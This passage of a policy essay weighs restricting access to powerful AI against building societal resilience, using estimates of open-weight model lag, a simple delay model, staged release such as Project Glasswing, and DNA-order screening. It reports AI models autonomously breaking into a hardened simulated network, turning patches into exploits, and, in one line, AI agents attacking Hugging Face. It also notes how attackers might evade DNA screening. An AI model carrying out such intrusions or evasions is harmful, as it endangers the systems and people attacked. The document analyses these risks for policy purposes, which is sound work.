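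Hendrycks and colleagues partly meet this challenge by naming a limit, a model that matches an expert virologist. But restrictions can grow even if the limit stays fixed, because if training gets cheaper, more developers will be able to reach it and the government will have to watch more of them. A legislature could reduce this danger by putting an expiry date on each restriction, though legislatures often renew such laws without much debate.

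The reply ends by warning that if we rely on nonproliferation, one breakthrough that made training cheaper could cause instability, and the damage would be greater in a society that hadn't invested in resilience. This is a good argument against neglecting resilience, but governments can restrict access and build resilience at the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor might answer that governments won't do both in practice. A president can restrict a few companies by decree, whereas resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, so politicians may choose only the easier measure.

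That is plausible, but their own account gives a reason to doubt that nonproliferation is the main obstacle. In 2025 they noted the long-standing complaint that governments massively underinvest in preventing pandemics. Governments were underinvesting long before anyone proposed restricting AI, so rejecting nonproliferation wouldn't necessarily lead them to invest more.

### Uranium and encryption

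Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Even so, restricting them took an international inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent physical bottleneck for AI, but Hendrycks and colleagues think the advanced chips that developers need in large numbers are one.

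Nuclear history suggests that restricting materials works better than restricting knowledge. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, with help from spies. According to Bostrom, it would have needed only another year or two without them. Secrecy therefore did little to stop a determined state. But only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. The scarcity of the materials, along with treaties and inspections, seems to have limited the spread of the weapons much more than secrecy did.

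Chips resemble uranium in that they are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and inspectors can count them. But physics determines roughly how much uranium a bomb requires, while better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips that a given AI capability requires. Bostrom thinks it would be sensible to discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because a cheaper method would weaken an important barrier to proliferation. The equivalent research in AI is work on more efficient algorithms, which researchers around the world are already doing, most of them for very good reasons.

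Encryption software is the better comparison once a model's weights are public, because anyone could copy it. The US government still restricted its export, proposed "backdoors" that would let officials read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Courts and the executive branch eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

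Narayanan and Kapoor take the encryption episode as a warning against restricting useful software. The warning is good, but encryption mainly protects its users, and the government feared that criminals could use it to hide what they said. A model that helped people make pathogens would be much more dangerous in itself. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' rule, governments should have let encryption spread because it favours defenders. The episode also shows that a democracy can reverse a mistaken restriction, though that may not make up for the investigation the programmer faced.

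Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples suggests a compromise. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed criminalising the distribution of bomb-making information on the internet. The law that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. A similar law for AI could punish someone who fine-tuned a model for a terrorist without punishing a company that published a model for general use. But such a law works mainly by deterrence, and the people Bostrom worries about don't care whether they get caught.

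AI resembles uranium most closely before training, when a developer still has to assemble thousands of chips that a government can track. After an open release, it resembles encryption software, which nobody managed to contain. The comparison with uranium is then too optimistic, because a thief can use a bomb's worth of uranium only once, but anyone who downloads a model can use it repeatedly and share copies.

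## Judging whether defences can be built in time

Nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it, so restricting access mostly delays its spread. The faster defenders can work, the more useful that delay is. Narayanan and Kapoor want society to become more resilient, which they treat as an alternative to nonproliferation. But a short period of nonproliferation could also be worthwhile if society uses it to become more resilient.

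Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute takes the idea of resilience from Marchant and Stevens, who describe four ways to govern a new technology. Governments can analyse its risks or take precautions before it does harm, and they can impose liability or rely on resilience afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks are too hard to determine in advance for risk analysis or precaution to work well. They also don't want society to just wait for harm, so their version of resilience includes preparation. It covers shocks that haven't yet hurt anyone, such as the theft of a model's weights, as well as recovery from damage.

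Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) propose something similar in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. This definition separates defence from restriction, because it holds fixed how widely the capability has spread. They present adaptation as a complement to policies on what companies develop and how it spreads, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mostly want resilience to replace such policies.

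### Four groups of measures

Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals into four groups:

| Group | Examples | If AI became superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting society in general | A free press, fair labour markets, other foundations of democracy | Still helpful |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, technical experts in government, international cooperation, AI literacy | Still helpful |
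| Preparing specific defences | Early warning systems, defences against known AI risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, reports of adverse events, protection for researchers and whistleblowers | Still helpful |
| Spreading AI and authority over it | Competition, open model releases, wide access to AI for defence, several regulators instead of one | Might make the AI harder to control |

"AI as Normal Technology" calls the policies in every row but the last "no regret" because they should help whatever happens to AI. They still take money and political effort, so a government could regret spending too much on them. But a government can adopt all of them before anyone settles the dispute about superintelligence, even if it also restricts access to powerful models.

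Unlike the other measures, those in the last row partly conflict with buying time. An open release gives a capability to defenders and attackers on the same day. A government or company that wants defenders to have a head start therefore has to postpone some of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, even if it agrees with them about superintelligence.

### How long a dangerous capability stays scarce

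The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, also thinks that restrictions on a dangerous ability gradually stop working as training gets cheaper. The best models keep getting more expensive, so few companies can build them. But a government that wants to keep terrorists from getting AI help with an attack on the power grid has to restrict a fixed level of ability, and every year more people can build models that reach it.

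Toner calls the interval before a dangerous ability spreads an *adaptation buffer*. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. They might train the operators of power grids and water systems, build new defensive software or plan how the economy would recover from a large attack. Toner would lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and by delaying their spread through limited nonproliferation. She opposes indefinite nonproliferation because she thinks it would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

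One way to estimate the length of the buffer is to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which only their developers can run. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI put this lag at an average of four months. Its researchers combined scores from many tests into a capability index. They calculated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May by taking the best open-weight model available and finding the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better.

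This method favours open-weight models. The researchers repeatedly resampled the test scores, recalculated the index, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When they required its actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI adds that its figure may be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests (perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones) and the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

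The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model from the previous November. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations,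 and it warns against applying either result to abilities other than hacking.

AISI also said that the lag didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models had made in April 2026. Six months later, open-weight models hadn't quite matched it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model in October, scored 160 on an index of hacking ability. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had scored 165 in April and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 162. Mantell and Stewart put the lag at six to seven months, though some of the scores come from only a few tests.

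These estimates agree fairly well, given how much the methods differ. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open-weight models had made the dispute about restricting access irrelevant. That goes a little too far if restriction still gives defenders half a year, though half a year is very little time for a hospital or a legislature.

### A simple model of delay

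A little mathematics shows how much a lead of a few months is worth. Suppose defenders start work as soon as a new capability exists, and the weaknesses it could exploit shrink at a constant rate *h*. After *t* months, a fraction *e*^(−*ht*) of them remains. Attackers get the capability after *L* months, and from then on they do damage in proportion to the weaknesses that are left. The total expected loss is proportional to the sum of the remaining weaknesses from month *L* onwards:

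∫ *e*^(−*ht*) d*t*, from *L* to infinity, = *e*^(−*hL*) / *h*.

If weaknesses halve every *T* months, then *h* is about 0.693/*T*, and a lead of *L* months multiplies the loss by 2^(−*L*/*T*). A four-month lead cuts the loss by about 37% if weaknesses halve every six months, but by only about 11% if they halve every 24 months.

The table gives the expected loss for several leads. It counts the loss with no lead and the slowest defenders as 100.

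| Weaknesses halve every | No lead | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 100 | 89 | 82 | 71 |
| 12 months | 50 | 40 | 33 | 25 |
| 6 months | 25 | 16 | 11 | 6 |

Faster defence reduces losses more than a longer lead does. Defenders who halve their weaknesses every 12 months and have no lead suffer less than defenders who take 24 months to do so and have a year's lead. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that resilience should come first. However, speed also makes a lead more valuable, so defenders with a four-month lead who get faster both reduce their losses and gain more from the delay.

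Delay therefore helps least in sectors that are slow to fix their weaknesses, which is where people might most want it. A sector that fixes its weaknesses four times as slowly needs a lead four times as long for the same proportional benefit. A hospital system with a 24-month half-life would need a lead of 16 months to cut its losses by 37%, more than twice the longest recent estimate of the lag.

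### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that defenders start on the first day. If they spend three months getting access to a new AI system and hiring people who can use it, a four-month lead shrinks to one month. A defender that is not allowed to use the system during the lead may gain nothing unless its software suppliers fix the flaws.

It also assumes that fixing a flaw never makes users less safe. But open-source developers often publish a fix before it reaches users, and anyone can study the fix to find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Finding and fixing more flaws could therefore make users less safe for a while. In the model, *h* should measure how quickly users install fixes, which is slower than the rate at which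 experts write them.

New software brings new weaknesses, and a better AI system may find old ones that nobody knew about. If weaknesses keep turning up at a steady rate, their number levels off above zero, and attackers keep doing damage however long they had to wait. Each new model also starts a new buffer before defenders have finished using the last one. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together.

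The most serious omission is the possibility that the loss isn't proportional to the number of weaknesses. An attacker who needs only one way into a network is almost as well off with 630 weaknesses as with 1,000. If a single successful attack would do harm that society couldn't recover from, a lead that delays the first attack is useful mainly if defenders use it to fix almost every weakness.

### Attack and defence in cybersecurity

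Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that defenders can keep up comes from tools that find software flaws automatically, such as *fuzzers*, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that for years such tools have been better than people at finding flaws. Anyone could download them, including attackers, but software makers had deeper access to their own programs and could test them more thoroughly. The tools became a standard part of defence, and governments didn't have to restrict them.

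Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were rough. When computer worms first spread over the internet, attackers had the advantage for a time, and 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by improving browsers and operating systems, paying outsiders to report flaws and distributing fixes faster. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and they worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies.

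The comparison with fuzzers is less reassuring about using flaws than about finding them. A fuzzer only finds flaws, and a skilled person still has to turn a flaw into an attack and get through the rest of the network. Recent AI systems can also do this work. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AISI built a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI told the models to take administrative control of the research department's computers, with no other guidance.

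Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour that none of AISI's earlier simulations had produced.

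The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, and an accidental fault in a router gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. The network also had no security team. A company with people watching its network might have noticed an intruder within 15 hours, and detecting and stopping intruders is the kind of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor want more organisations to have. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, although it said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

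The test also shows why an average lag can be a poor guide to danger. A modest improvement in a model's general ability can take it from always failing on a difficult network to always succeeding. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news report from November 2026, describes a milder case, from a comparison by the testing company Vals. A restricted OpenAI model completed about 81% of the objectives in two simulated break-ins, and a freely available DeepSeek model completed 73%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the models had to use one company's network to get into another's. There the OpenAI model completed 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model completed 21. But an attempt cost only $2 or $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, so an attacker using DeepSeek could afford many more tries.

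### What early access let defenders find

In 2026, the leading companies began giving defenders a head start. In April, under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected large firms access to Mythos Preview, a model that finds flaws in software and writes programs that exploit them, without releasing it to the public. This was meant to let the firms find the flaws in their own products before attackers did.

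A social media post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a paper on the results. The paper compares 13 American firms in the project, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, with 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic had excluded. The 13 firms each disclosed 36 more flaws a month than the 29 they would otherwise have disclosed, an increase of about 120%. Their own security teams went from finding about four flaws a month to 32. Independent researchers who had been searching these firms' software for flaws moved on to other companies, so firms outside the project may have benefited a little too.

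This is good evidence that early access helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Anthropic chose which firms took part, and those firms may have been planning to look harder for flaws anyway. When the paper compares the participants with 26 large non-Chinese firms instead, the gain falls to about 40%.

The paper also counts the flaws that firms disclosed, but this is little help in estimating *h* because nobody knows how many flaws remain. Suppose a firm discloses and fixes 65 flaws a month. If its software has 650 serious flaws, it is removing a tenth of them each month. If it kept removing a tenth of the remainder each month, half would be gone in about seven months. If the software has 6,500, the monthly share is a hundredth, and halving them at that rate would take almost six years.

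There is less evidence about OpenAI's GPT-6 models. In a 5 November announcement reproduced by Mediafax, OpenAI says it used GPT-6 Cyber, a version available only to selected customers, in its research on the Linux operating system. It says security teams at Mozilla, Cisco and other companies were also using the model, but it doesn't say how many flaws they had fixed.

We can also judge these projects by looking at what happened when similar abilities became public. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He had argued that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos, and that little had changed in the month after its release. A wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software then followed, which some people called "Black October".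 Lambert still largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He regards reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system is responding.

Lambert's evidence only weakly supports his claim about April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, some of the world's largest software makers had spent months using Mythos to find flaws in their products. If the consequences of GLM-5.3 were mild, that head start may be part of the reason. GLM-5.3 also scored below Mythos on Epoch AI's index. The autumn of 2026 is therefore a better test of staged release than of immediate open release, and it is too early to say how well staged release worked.

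Open-weight models have also helped defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks that a system which stops one attack can stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, finds this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has many AI engineers who can put a new model to work at once and most hospitals don't.

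### Why biology is different

For biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor would also put the main defences outside the AI model. Besides screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, they propose using AI to assess the risks of new compounds. They also propose asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, so that others can close the gaps the experts find. Toner also lists vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment and better systems for spotting outbreaks.

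Defenders against pathogens lack several of the advantages that software makers have. A company can send a fix to a billion devices at almost no cost, but every dose of a vaccine has to be manufactured and distributed. Early access to AI may help researchers design a vaccine sooner without speeding up trials and manufacturing as much. The lags AISI measured don't apply either, because they concern only hacking. Toner thought the adaptation buffer for known pathogens had already begun, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. The laboratory trial in 2025 found little such help, but defenders are meant to use the buffer to prepare before the danger is certain.

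Narayanan and Kapoor mention the screening of DNA orders as a defence, and so does Toner. Companies that make DNA for laboratories around the world can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and may also check who the customer is. This works whether the attacker got the sequence from an AI system or a textbook, and it doesn't restrict anyone's use of AI.

Screening's weak point is coverage. If 18 of 20 suppliers screen their orders, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 90% chance of facing a check, but one who knows which two don't screen can order from either of them. Voluntary screening by most of the industry may therefore stop careless attackers but do little against careful ones. An attacker might also split a dangerous sequence among several suppliers so that no single order looks suspicious. Suppliers can't easily detect this unless they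 share information.

American policy has not closed this gap. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for screening rules, but these required only federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screened orders. Suppliers had no general duty to screen everyone else's. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and that May told officials to revise or replace the resulting screening framework. Screening is the most obvious biological defence and has little to do with the dispute over superintelligence, yet it had become less settled by the time AI companies were warning that their models might soon help novices.

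Screening also doesn't fit the smooth curve of the delay model, because protection would stay low while officials and legislators worked on a rule and rise sharply once it applied to every supplier. If the rule took 24 months, a seven-month lead would cut the time in which attackers had the capability and could still find an unscreened supplier from 24 months to 17, or by about 29%. If it took only six months, the lead would cover the whole period. A few months of delay could therefore be very valuable for biology, but only if the government had nearly finished the rule when the delay began.

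### Whether governments will do the work

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this problem and blame the weakness of the US federal government on veto points and procedure that have accumulated over decades. The government had taken no concrete action even on transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides of the debate support. On cyber risks, the most they could point to was a letter from members of Congress urging better coordination.

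The admission that governments are unlikely to provide resilience weakens the argument of "AI as Normal Technology" more than the paper acknowledges. The paper argues that restricting AI is harder to justify when a less restrictive alternative would work, and it offers resilience as that alternative. If the government is unlikely to build resilience before a dangerous capability spreads, then it isn't really available for that capability, and by the paper's own test a restriction needs less justification.

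They reasonably reply that a restriction would last only a few months. If the government does nothing in that time, society is hardly safer when the restriction stops working, so weak government is a problem for both policies. In the delay model, too, a lead has almost no value when *h* is close to zero. A government could try to extend the restriction, but it would then face the growing burden of enforcement that Toner, like Narayanan and Kapoor, warns about.

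Weak government also matters more in biosecurity than in software security. Microsoft can fix Windows without waiting for Congress, and the gains from Project Glasswing came from private firms protecting their own products. A school that runs old software on a small budget is less likely to manage without help. In biology, private companies have less reason to act, because a supplier that screens orders carefully pays for the screening while everyone shares the benefit, and its customers can switch to a cheaper rival. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in resilience is therefore most justified for large software companies and least justified for biosecurity.

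### Staged release as temporary nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor define nonproliferation as limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI capabilities. Staged release, in which a company gives a model to selected defenders before anyone else, is therefore a form of nonproliferation, though a temporary and usually voluntary one.

It also centralises control in a way Narayanan and Kapoor dislike, because the developer decides who counts as a defender. Anthropic chose mostly very large firms, with JPMorganChase the only bank among the 13, and left out every Chinese company. This was perhaps the quickest way to protect many people, since billions use these firms' software. But the hospitals and power grids that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about had to rely on their suppliers' fixes.

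Narayanan and Kapoor's position already allows for temporary restrictions. In May 2026 they called Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants "important but insufficient", and said that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They also think testing before release could give defenders more time. Toner goes a little further and says she favours nonproliferation if that means keeping new models private for a while. All three object to treating restriction as a lasting solution. Toner says many people who call for nonproliferation mean only a delay of a year or two. Part of the dispute may therefore be about what the word means.

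A delay needs an end, though, or it becomes the kind of lasting restriction that "AI as Normal Technology" opposes. In the delay model, each extra month of lead cuts the remaining loss by about 11% if weaknesses halve every six months, but by only about 3% if they halve every 24 months. The slowest defenders therefore gain least from an extension, yet they are the most likely to ask for one because they will never feel ready. A fixed date or a list of defences to complete would give defenders a deadline and make it harder for a temporary restriction to last indefinitely.

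A harder problem for staged release is that Anthropic and OpenAI can hold back their own models but can't make other developers wait. The defenders' lead lasts until a capable developer publishes its model's weights, and in 2026 the first to do so has often been a Chinese company. The Next Web reports that a new voluntary framework, under which the White House reviews some leading models for cyber risk, so far doesn't cover open models. If Z.ai released a model with Astra's hacking ability, the defenders' lead would end, however careful OpenAI had been.

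Governments could require developers of open-weight models to wait as well, perhaps for six months after finding that a model has a specified dangerous ability. Like a ban on releasing expert-level virologist models, this rule would have two of Narayanan and Kapoor's three marks of an extraordinary intervention, even if a legislature passed it in the normal way. It would also be of little use without China's agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept short-run restriction, which could include this rule, though the rule comes close to the restrictions on open-weight models that they warn against.
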